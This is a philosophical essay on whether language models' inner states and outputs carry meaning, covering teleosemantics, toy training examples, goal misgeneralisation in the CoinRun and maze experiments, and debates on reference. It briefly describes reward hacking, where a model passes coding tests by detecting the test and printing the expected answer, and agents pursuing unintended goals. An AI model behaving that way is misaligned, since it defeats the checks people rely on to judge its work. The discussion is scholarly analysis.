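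## Whether training selects for the world or for text, from 2022

Suppose a language model has an inner state that makes it write "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is". During training, that state went together with a fact, that Canberra is the capital, and with a pattern in the text, that "Canberra" often follows those words. Coelho Mollo and Millière's case for content requires that training kept the state because it carried information about the world. But training may have kept it because of the pattern, and the state would then be about words. The fact would only have accompanied the pattern, like the shine on the beetles' waxed shells.

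*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that language models have more trouble meeting the selection condition than people have noticed. It claims that a pre-trained model's activations represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to occur together), and that fine-tuning then redirects the activations towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their judgements of the model's answers.

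These views differ on what counts as a mistake. Suppose most web pages repeat the myth that goldfish forget everything after three seconds. A model that writes "three seconds" matches the statistics of the text but is wrong about goldfish. If the people who rate its answers believe the myth, it also matches their beliefs. The paper adds that a system can be competent about the world without representing it, at least where the competence is understanding. That would make the dispute matter less, though people who use the system to learn about goldfish would still need true answers.

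### What the reward depends on

The fact that a model has access to the world only through text is not enough to show that training selects for text rather than for the world. A frog detects flies only through light, but Neander argued that responding to the light is how it responds to the fly. A frog that responded perfectly to patterns on its retina but never caught anything would have starved.

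In pre-training, getting the facts right helps only as a way of getting the text right, because the error depends only on the next token. If the text names Sydney as Australia's capital, a model that predicts "Canberra" has a larger error, and gradient descent moves it away from the truth. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes patterns in the world from patterns in how people describe it. A model learns the second kind, such as that "Paris" occurs with "France", or that "squeaky clean" occurs where people describe cleanliness. Cojocariu adds that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals without language, which selection tested by whether they ate and escaped danger, and that it explains much less about systems that training tests for suitable language.

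A follower of Millikan would probably object to the word "statistics". A beaver's splash represents danger here and now, not how often splashes accompany danger. Similarly, a prediction succeeds if a certain word comes next, so the state that produces it would be about that word rather than a frequency.

A better reply is that inner states need not represent whatever earns the reward. A rat rewarded only for reaching the food can still learn which corner of the maze it is in. Similarly, the Othello network's error depended only on the next move, yet the network came to track the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that in some domains prediction may select for states that track "the structure generating the data". *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also takes seriously the possibility that models trained on text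 represent the world, provided that a match between inner structure and the world plays the right role. So a model's states could be about the world even though only text affects its error. This depends on whether the model had to track the world to predict the text or could predict it in an easier way.

Fine-tuning needs a different reply, since raters reward answers they believe. But developers also reward models for writing programs that pass tests run by a computer, and this reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. A state that persists because it helped to produce working code has a history that includes more than human beliefs. The free-rider problem returns on a smaller scale, because a model can also earn the reward with code that detects the test and prints the expected answer.

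### Which differences prediction preserves

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a theorem about when predicting text requires a model to keep two states of the world apart. Let W be the state of the world, C the text so far, Y the next token, and X the model's code for the state of the world, which may give two states the same code. Then:

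Lowest possible average error = H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the state of the world. The second, the penalty for merging states, measures how much knowing W would still help someone who had only the text and the code. The penalty is zero exactly when the model merges only states that give the same next-token probabilities in practically every training context.

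Suppose that Joan's cat is equally likely to be at home or at the vet, and that the next word after "The cat is" is either "here" or "away". The word is "here" with probability 0.9 if the cat is at home and 0.1 if the cat is at the vet. A model that distinguishes the two states has an average error of about 0.325. A model that merges them does best by giving each word a probability of 0.5, which raises the error to about 0.693, a penalty of 0.368. If only one training context in a hundred depends on where the cat is, the average penalty across all contexts is less than 0.004.

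Dalla Riva predicts that pressure towards simpler codes will remove low-value distinctions first. A model that is perfect on its training text can still fail at new tasks that need distinctions the text never required. Further training can restore a distinction if the new tasks depend on it.

Dalla Riva tested the theory with a very small language model and translations of three books, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and *The Communist Manifesto*. The "state of the world" was the language of the passage. As the set of contexts grew, the number of groups of languages that a perfect code had to keep apart rose from one to two, three and then five, and the measured penalty matched the theorem.

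The result is useful because it replaces a vague question about whether models track the world with one about which differences their training text makes worth tracking. But it doesn't settle the free-rider objection. A model is penalized for missing a difference in the world only if that difference affects the text, so whenever the theorem requires a model to distinguish two states, two patterns of text differ as well. The language of a passage is also a feature of the text itself. And the theorem describes the best possible code but doesn't show that gradient descent will find it.

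Another argument that training selects for the world starts from similarities between networks. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", according to which large networks arrive at similar internal structures, even when some learn from text and others from images, because they are all approaching the structure of a single reality. As evidence, they gave different networks the same inputs and checked whether the networks represented the same inputs as similar to each other. Two networks agree on this measure if, for example, both place *cat* close to *fox* and far from *fence*.

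Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that such agreement can't solve Fodor's disjunction problem. The agreement shows that two networks organise their inputs similarly, but not what their states are about or when those states would be wrong. They also describe a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger networks offer more opportunities for chance correlations. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, leaving only more modest, local ones. Landau and Keren recommend asking what a network's activations contribute to a particular task. That is sound advice, but even a complete answer may leave two possible contents if the task always rewarded both.

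### Two features that always agree

A very small model shows what training does when two inputs predict the correct output equally well. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. In every training example, the two inputs and the correct output are either all 1 or all −1. Either input alone would be enough for a perfect score.

Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so here the weights grow equally until they add up to 1, which leaves both at 0.5.

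Now double the second input, so that it is 2 or −2. It is no more useful than before, but, as happened with the coin tester, the larger input's weight grows twice as fast, so w₂ is always twice w₁. Training stops when w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, which gives weights of 0.2 and 0.4. Both models are perfect on the training examples. They differ when the inputs part:

| Test | Equal inputs (weights 0.5 and 0.5) | Second input doubled (weights 0.2 and 0.4) |
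|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 1 | 1 |
| First positive, second absent | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| First absent, second positive | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| First positive, second negative | 0 | −0.6 |
| First negative, second positive | 0 | 0.6 |

When the inputs conflict, the first model's output favours neither, and the second model's output follows the larger input. The result of training therefore depends on a feature's size as well as its usefulness, and the size may be as arbitrary as a choice between inches and centimetres. The result also depends on the starting weights. If the first model starts with weights of 0.6 and 0, it ends with 0.8 and 0.2 and follows the first input in a conflict.

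Neither input is a free rider, since each helped reduce the error. In the second model, however, one input provides 80% of the correct output and the other 20%. Selection theories usually treat selection for a property as all or nothing, which leaves out these proportions. Training seems to have selected for responding to both inputs, and this history doesn't seem to determine which one the output is about when they conflict. If the output represented whichever input contributed most, its content would depend on the choice of units.

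The comparison with language models is loose, because a fact about Australia is not a second input alongside the text. But text does reflect facts, some only faintly. A common phrase recurs nearly verbatim on thousands of pages, while a fact that contradicts it may appear on only a few. Training could lead a model to rely mainly on the phrase, even if the fact would have predicted most of the text equally well.

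### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues found a similar effect in agents. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on many of them. The character starts at the left, and during training the coin was always at the far right. Touching the coin was the only way to earn a reward. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still handled the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, sometimes hitting the coin by accident on the way.

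In the original levels, an agent that seeks coins would earn the same rewards as one that runs to the end, so training could not favour one over the other. The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place on some levels. Even a small share of such levels made the agents much less likely to miss the coin. To see why a few can be enough, suppose the coin is away from the end in 5 levels out of 100, and an agent that runs to the end hits it by accident in 2 of them. That agent collects 97 coins, while a perfect coin-seeker collects 100. This small difference always favours the coin-seeker, so it adds up over a long training run.

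In a second experiment, agents earned rewards by opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents collected keys they had no use for. The two candidates here were a means, collecting keys, and an end, opening chests, rather than two things in one place.

### A mistake or a different goal

An agent that runs past the coin may want the coin and wrongly represent it as being at the end of the level, or it may want to reach the end and represent everything correctly. The kimu that ran to a red flag presented the same choice between descriptions.

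On Millikan's theory, the content of the state that guides the agent's run depends on what the parts that control the running needed to succeed. In training they succeeded only when the run ended at a coin, so the state means something like *coin this way*, which is false in the new levels. On Neander's theory, the content depends on what the agent's visual system came to respond to. If it responds to the wall at the end, the state represents the wall and is correct, because there is a wall.

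Papineau would begin with the desire. Training reinforced it because it led to the end of the level, which led to the coin, which led to the reward. His rule of taking the most immediate effect seems to favour reaching the end, in which case the agent gets what it wants. For Shea, training stabilised both reaching the end and getting the coin, and the agent achieved both despite many different obstacles. His account therefore seems to allow both contents until something in the agent's inner workings favours one.

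*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes to ignore the training history. On this view, a system has the "deployment function" of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A part's function is whatever it does that helps the system do this, even if nobody knows about the part. For example, Roman concrete resists seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates. Forming the plates was the minerals' function because it helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted, even though they didn't know about it. The main argument for the proposal is practical. Researchers who look inside a network usually want to know why it succeeds or fails at its present task, and what training once rewarded may be irrelevant to that.

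That suits engineers well, but it gives an unexpected result for CoinRun. If people use the agent to collect coins, the agent as a whole fails when it runs past one. But if no part of it tracks coins, no part contributes to collecting them *by* tracking them, so no part has that function on this definition. The theory therefore implies that the agent malfunctions even though nothing in it misrepresents where the coin is. The contents the theory does assign also depend on people's purposes, so they are derived, like the fuel gauge's.

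Another approach is to look for the answer inside the network. In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven channels (sets of activations laid out like a map of the maze) that tracked the cheese even though the agent often ignored it, and they could partly control where the agent went by altering these channels. They concluded that the agent had several goals, which depended on the context.

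This makes the choice between a mistake and a different goal look too simple, at least for that agent. The agent resembles the model with weights of 0.2 and 0.4, which responds to both inputs but not equally. Its cheese-tracking states are plausibly about cheese on both Neander's theory and Millikan's. It remains unclear whether running to the corner was a mistake or reflected a stronger goal of reaching it.

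### Running the training again

An engineer can retrain a network many times with the coin in a different place and from different starting weights, but nobody can repeat the evolution of frogs in a pond where the flies are not small, dark, moving things. This difference might seem to make the indeterminacy problem easier for machines.

But the rerun agent has a different history. If it seeks coins, this shows that training with scattered coins produces coin-seekers, not what the first agent's states were about. Artiga made the same complaint about imagining frogs that evolved to detect red triangles.

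Two other uses of the laboratory avoid this complaint. First, engineers can save copies of the network throughout its actual training and test each copy on levels with the coin moved, without letting it learn from them. If the copies that training was still improving already ignored the coin, then coin-tracking played no part in the runs that earned the rewards. This test gives evidence about the causes in the first agent's own history, which biologists can rarely get for a frog.

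Second, engineers can choose a training history that separates the candidate contents. If the coin and the end of the level are often in different places, training can reward seeking one and not the other. This doesn't tell us what a state produced by earlier training meant, but it can give a new state more definite content. In 2025 Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods that look for levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent with the wrong goal does badly where the two goals conflict, so these methods should present more of those levels. In simple grid worlds, they were better at preventing goal misgeneralisation than choosing levels at random, though they didn't always succeed.

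The same approach could test whether fine-tuning selects for truth or for opinion. Researchers could collect questions that a measurement can settle and that most raters get wrong. Training on the raters' judgements would then favour different answers from training on the measurements. Pre-training is harder to change in this way, because its error is calculated by comparing the model's predictions with text. Even if researchers replaced false sentences with true ones, the model would still succeed by matching the sentences.

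Some properties are present in every training history, so changing the training and rerunning it cannot remove them. An agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants the reward for touching it behave alike unless someone separates the coin from the reward. Engineers can do that by giving no reward for some coins, but whatever they reward instead will also come with a reward. The property of enhancing fitness raises the same problem for natural selection.

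### Whether selection needs an organised user

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics can't explain how a system first comes to have representations. Wu means states that are directed at something, that the system uses in ways sensitive to what they are about, and that can be wrong by a standard within the system's own organisation. Like other theories of content, teleosemantics relies at some step on concepts that apply only to a system already organised to represent. For example, Dretske's learning period gives a state the function of indicating something, but only in a creature already built so that it can acquire and use such a function. Explaining where that organisation came from requires another explanation of the same kind.

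The objection has some force against theories that begin with a frog, whose eye and tongue are already in place. A network begins with nothing so well organised, so we can see what the first step requires. Suppose a network has two weights in a row. The first, u, multiplies an input of 1 to give an inner state, and the second, v, multiplies that state to give the output, so the output is u × v. The correct output is 1, and u starts at 0.1 and v at 0.

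At first the inner state has no effect on the output, because v is zero, so gradient descent can't improve u. But it can improve v, and with a step size of 0.5 the first step raises v to 0.1. The state now affects the output, and the second step raises both weights to about 0.2. From then on, gradient descent can improve each weight because the other is no longer zero.

So selection for a state requires a user, meaning something that already makes the state affect the result. That user need not represent anything, and an arbitrary starting weight was enough to produce one. If content needs only a producer and a user that training has fitted to each other, this answers the objection that explanations by selection must assume what they explain.

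Wu also requires that a failure count as a failure within the system's own organisation, and not only for an outside observer. In ordinary training, a separate program calculates the error, and it plays no part when people later use the network. An animal that goes hungry has something like the test inside it. Millikan's theory doesn't require this, since a beaver's false alarm is false even if no beaver ever notices. But anyone who thinks a belief must be subject to a standard its owner can apply has a reason to treat trained networks differently from animals.

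Wu also distinguishes states that encode statistical regularities from states that the system uses according to what they are about. That can't be the whole difference, because a state may both encode regularities and be used in this way, as the Othello activations are.

### Different answers for different subjects

Text is tied to different parts of the world in different ways, a distinction missing from the argument so far. Arithmetic has strict formal rules, like the board games Coelho Mollo and Millière had in mind.

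In a text full of correct sums, the token after "417 + 268 =" is "685" because 417 plus 268 is 685. A small network can't easily memorise the answers for all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and the phrases that often follow "417" don't help it predict the answer. If the network correctly answers sums that weren't in its training data, it has probably learned some procedure that keeps track of quantities. In Dalla Riva's terms, merging two different totals carries a high penalty, because the next token depends entirely on the total.

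Even in arithmetic, training rewards matching the text. If people often write that 7 × 8 is 54, a network predicts text better by answering "54" where they would. Researchers can use this mistake to separate the correct answer from what people write. One can also dispute whether a state represents the number 685 or the numeral "685". A state more plausibly represents the number if it responds to both "685" and "six hundred and eighty-five" and contributes to sums in the same way in either case. This is easier to accept on Millikan's theory than on Neander's, because numbers don't cause anything.

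Geography is an intermediate case. Distances between cities constrain what people write about journeys, climates and borders, so tracking them may help a model, but familiar phrases are often enough. The same model could therefore have states about numbers and boards, less definite states about cities, and states about goldfish whose correctness depends only on what people say.

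## Whether a model's words can inherit meaning, from 2024

Whether a model's sentences mean anything is a different question from whether its inner states have content. A railway timetable has no inner states but can still contain a false sentence. Similarly, a chatbot that prints "Sydney is the capital of Australia" might have printed something false even if nothing inside it is about Australia. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that people have mostly used theories of mental content to judge whether chatbots use words meaningfully, when they needed a theory of language.

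The timetable is an easy case because a person wrote it. An example adapted from Hilary Putnam is at the other extreme. An ant crawling across a beach happens to trace the shape of an English sentence, but it hasn't used a sentence. A chatbot's sentence may also be new, but its resemblance to English isn't a coincidence.

Ruth Millikan's account of public language suggests why that might matter. She developed it alongside her theory of inner representation, but in the account of language, selection acts on words and grammatical forms rather than on the speaker's brain.

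### Why people keep a word

Joan says "fox" because other people said it before her. Millikan (2021), in *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, counts an act as a reproduction of earlier acts if its form would have been different had theirs been different. If everyone around Joan had said "tod", she would say "tod" too. The copying may be indirect, as when one person trains another. According to *Language Conventions Made Simple*, such patterns spread partly through the weight of precedent and not, for example, because they work better than any alternative; "tod" would have worked as well as "fox".

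A word needs more than precedent to stay in use. When Joan calls out "Fox!", her neighbour shuts his henhouse and saves his hens. He will therefore respond the same way next time, and Joan, who likes his eggs, will keep warning him. Millikan (2014), in *The Language - Thought Partnership*, calls an effect that encourages both speakers and hearers to continue in this way an expression's stabilizing function, which is roughly its literal meaning. Grammatical forms have such functions too. The function of statements is to produce true beliefs in hearers, and the function of commands is to get hearers to comply.

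An expression needs to perform its function only often enough to be worth keeping, so it can survive many lies, jokes and mistakes. No one has to know what the function is. When a small child says "More juice!", one function of her words is to make someone believe that she wants juice, although she may not yet have the concepts of belief and desire.

An expression can have a function without being true or false, as "Hello!" does. "There is a fox by the fence" can be false because it guides hearers successfully only if it corresponds to the world by the rules of English, as a bee's dance must correspond to the nectar's location. A particular utterance can also have a second function, which comes from the speaker's purpose. If Joan says there is a fox only to get her neighbour out of the house, her purpose conflicts with the function of her words, but they still mean that there is a fox.

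### Following a word into a chatbot

Suppose Joan writes on a local website that a fox has been in her garden. She uses the word "fox" because it has long helped people communicate about foxes. Engineers then copy the page into a collection of training text. This copying preserves her words as well as a photocopier would.

Next, a program splits the text into tokens and gives each type of token a number. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that this step already loses information needed for meaning. The program chooses tokens for efficiency, so many of them are fragments with no meaning of their own, and "bat" gets the same number whether Joan is writing about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. But a telegraph also used the same pulses for both senses of "bat", and telegrams had meanings. Copying requires the word that comes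 out to depend on the word that went in, but the stages in between don't have to carry its meaning separately.

Training is harder to assess, because a chatbot that prints "fox" usually isn't repeating any one page. The word still passes Millikan's test for copying, since the chatbot would have learned to print "tod" if people had always written that. But to have a function, a word must also persist because of what it does, and gradient descent trains the model to predict "fox" wherever it came next in the text, whether or not the word helped anyone save their hens. The word's usefulness still affects training indirectly, because writers used "fox" only where it served a purpose. That seems to be enough, since a medieval scribe could copy a manuscript in a language he didn't know, and its words kept their meanings although he had no use for them himself.

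Finally, the program chooses each token partly at random from the probable ones. Hattiangadi and Schoubye contrast this with a person choosing among several ways to express a single thought. The difference is real, but choosing at random between two copies doesn't stop either from being a copy. If an engineer raised the randomness so far that fragments formed "fox" by chance, the result would be more like the ant's marks.

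Words with two meanings need more care because they have two histories. Millikan discusses a similar case, in which a hand raised at a meeting may be a vote or a request to speak, depending on which earlier raised hands were its causes and models. Suppose a chatbot, asked whether any mammals can fly, answers that a bat can. If people had always called the animal something else and used "bat" only for the sports equipment, the chatbot would have printed that other name. So this "bat" descends from uses of the word for the animal.

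Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that there is any fact about what "bat" means in such an answer. They say the network encodes the word in the same vector whatever it is about. That is true of the initial vector, but as Grindrod explains, later layers replace it with one that depends on the surrounding words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim is more plausible if a chatbot prints "A bat is stuck in the window" with no earlier text to connect the word with either history.

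### Grindrod's case for meaningful outputs

Grindrod holds this view partly because he doubts that pre-training gives a model's inner states any function that concerns the world. He imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose words don't refer to anything. The model would presumably still learn to predict the next token and write new text in the same style. This is a good reason to think that pre-training doesn't guarantee content about the world, but it doesn't show that pre-training never produces any, as it may have done in the Othello network.

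He also doubts that fine-tuning can supply what is missing. GPT-3 was already impressive without it, and he finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether a model has content. This is less odd on a historical theory, where a system's performance is a poor guide to which parts of its history matter. Millikan, for example, denies that Joan's accidental replica would have thoughts, even though it would perform exactly as well as Joan.

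If the doubts are justified, the outputs could still have meaning on Millikan's account of language, as long as they belong to the same lineage as human uses. Grindrod adds that a word's stabilizing function must help explain why the word appears on a given occasion. He thinks language models meet this condition because pre-training makes them sensitive to the factors that lead people to use a word. The ant doesn't meet it, and he thinks a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous one, probably doesn't either.

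The bigram model is a harder case than the ant, because its words do come from human text. Suppose it has learned only from "the cat by the fence saw the fox". It could then print "the fence saw the cat by the fox", in which every pair of adjacent words appears in the original. By Millikan's test the individual words are copies, but they form a sentence only by luck, because the model can't reproduce grammatical forms longer than two words. Perhaps its words inherit meanings but its sentences don't. A large language model reproduces grammatical forms as well as words, so there is a much stronger case that its sentences are meaningful.

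Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from Gareth Evans's account of names. On that account, some people have met the bearer of a name and can add to what the community knows about him, while others can only draw on this shared information. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, yet we can all use his name. Grindrod thinks language models are always in this second position. Evans, however, required speakers to intend to join the practice of using a name. In reply to the idea that meaning must come from intentions, Grindrod cites Emma Borg's suggestion that people may need intentions to establish a convention, but not every time they follow it.

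### Whether a word's history is enough

In their 2024 paper "Do Language Models' Words Refer?", Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen base their argument on the history of words rather than on functions. In their example, Luke reads an article that consists of one sentence, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats it. The sentence is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. But Luke has still made a claim about Peano, although he had never heard of him before and his only belief about him is wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that referring to someone takes very little. Luke's use of the name only has to connect with Peano through a community's earlier uses, and a model's training text consists of words with such histories.

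Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history alone can't determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen say that "water" refers to H2O, and not to a lookalike liquid on another planet, because only H2O has played a part in the history of our word. But all H2O contains oxygen, so oxygen has been part of that history from the beginning, yet "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. This is much like the free-rider problem, with a word in place of a trait. Ostertag concludes only that this argument fails to show that models can refer, not that they can't.

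Millikan's account does better here, because it makes a word's meaning depend on what kept the word in use. People who asked for water and got a cylinder of oxygen would soon have stopped asking that way. But the account doesn't do better in every case, since "water" has helped people get both H2O and a clear liquid they can drink, and its function may be no more precise than that of the frog's signal. That imprecision would be as much a problem for Joan's words as for a chatbot's.

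Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models may have a derivative kind of reference that depends on what people have done with words, but denies that this amounts to human understanding. Rhee also thinks that a chain of past uses doesn't explain how a model selects the right information in context, such as when it distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. That is a fair point about how models work, but a word might have a meaning even if we can't explain how the model came to choose it.

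### The case that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' outputs have no meaning. They claim that an expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if its user has certain intentions, and that language models can't have intentions of that kind.

In support of the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman called Sita who sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes that she means the sports bat. They expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false, which suggests that her intention determines what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the point applies generally, because any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and a speaker's intentions are needed to connect it with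 the conventions of one of them.

The judgement about Sita seems right, but Millikan could accept it. Sita said "bat" because of what she had learned from earlier uses of the word for the animal, so those uses are the models for hers. In people, an intention may connect an utterance with one set of precedents, but it doesn't follow that only an intention could do so.

Pronouns are a better example for Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," the history of "she" doesn't determine which woman was wearing the glasses, or whose they were. If a chatbot printed this with no further context, there might be no answer. Grindrod acknowledges that more work is needed on such expressions, and mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later conversation can sometimes settle what a word referred to. If it can't, the chatbot's sentence has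 an incomplete meaning, but still more meaning than the ant's sentence.

The second premise requires an account of intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow intentions to be implicit, so speakers needn't consciously decide to follow a convention each time they speak. It is enough that a thought containing Sita's concept of the animal causes her to say "bat". They argue that language models lack even implicit intentions, because models learn only to predict tokens, and any implicit beliefs they had would be about which tokens go together.

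But they also describe implicit beliefs as inner structures whose parts correspond to the parts of some system and vary with them. The Othello network learned only to predict moves, but its activations seem to correspond to the board in this way. So the training task alone doesn't rule out implicit beliefs. We have to look inside particular models, and for most subjects there is much less evidence than there is for Othello.

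Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject the idea that a model could defer to a community instead of having intentions of its own. They cite Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't thereby refer to the emperor. To borrow a name's reference, a speaker must intend to use the name as others did. Mandelkern and Linzen had accepted that such an intention may be necessary, but thought a general intention to belong to a linguistic community could be enough. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that such a general intention couldn't determine which of the two meanings of "bat" applies.

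Their own discussion contains a case that weakens this answer. Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, without knowing whether the speaker means the animal or the sports equipment, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." They accept that the first speaker's intention determines what she has reported, even though nothing in Sita's mind distinguishes the two meanings. They consider such cases rare, and could add that Sita at least intends to pass on what she heard. Still, if Sita can pass on a meaning this way, the person who repeats the words doesn't have to be the one who determines what they mean.

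Another comparison is with a photocopier, which has no intentions but can produce a meaningful copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the photocopier preserves what Carson wrote, while a language model produces new text. They also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If that community's texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would learn the same weights and produce the same strings. They conclude that a model's outputs aren't sensitive to meaning.

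The reply about new text is serious, and the defence must be that a new sentence gets its meaning from old words and grammatical forms. The argument about English* is weaker, because a photocopier would fail the same test. It would make the same marks whatever Carson's words meant. If a photocopy can still inherit their meaning, insensitivity to meaning can't be what prevents a model's output from doing so.

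Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that chatbots are useful because readers give their outputs an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. A reader who takes "bat" to mean the animal can learn from an output that bats fly. This explains how people can learn from meaningless strings, but it would also apply to the ant's marks if they happened to form a true sentence. It doesn't explain why chatbots produce useful sentences so much more often than ants do.

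### What this implies about beliefs

Even if Grindrod is right that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings, we can't infer that the chatbot believes them. On Millikan's account, a statement's function is to produce a true belief in the hearer, and it can have this function even when the speaker doesn't believe it, as Joan's lie about the fox shows. If a chatbot prints "I want to help you", the words mean what they would if a person had written them, and they are false if the system has no wants. They are also poor evidence that it has any, since people have written many such sentences and a model could learn to print them whether or not it wanted anything.

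Meaningless outputs also wouldn't show that a system has no beliefs. A frog has no language, but it can have states with content. Goldstein and Levinstein don't infer inner representations from what a model's sentences mean, so Grindrod's conclusion wouldn't strengthen their case. But if further evidence showed that a model had beliefs and intentions about foxes, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise would be false of that model, and their argument would no longer show that its sentences about foxes are meaningless.
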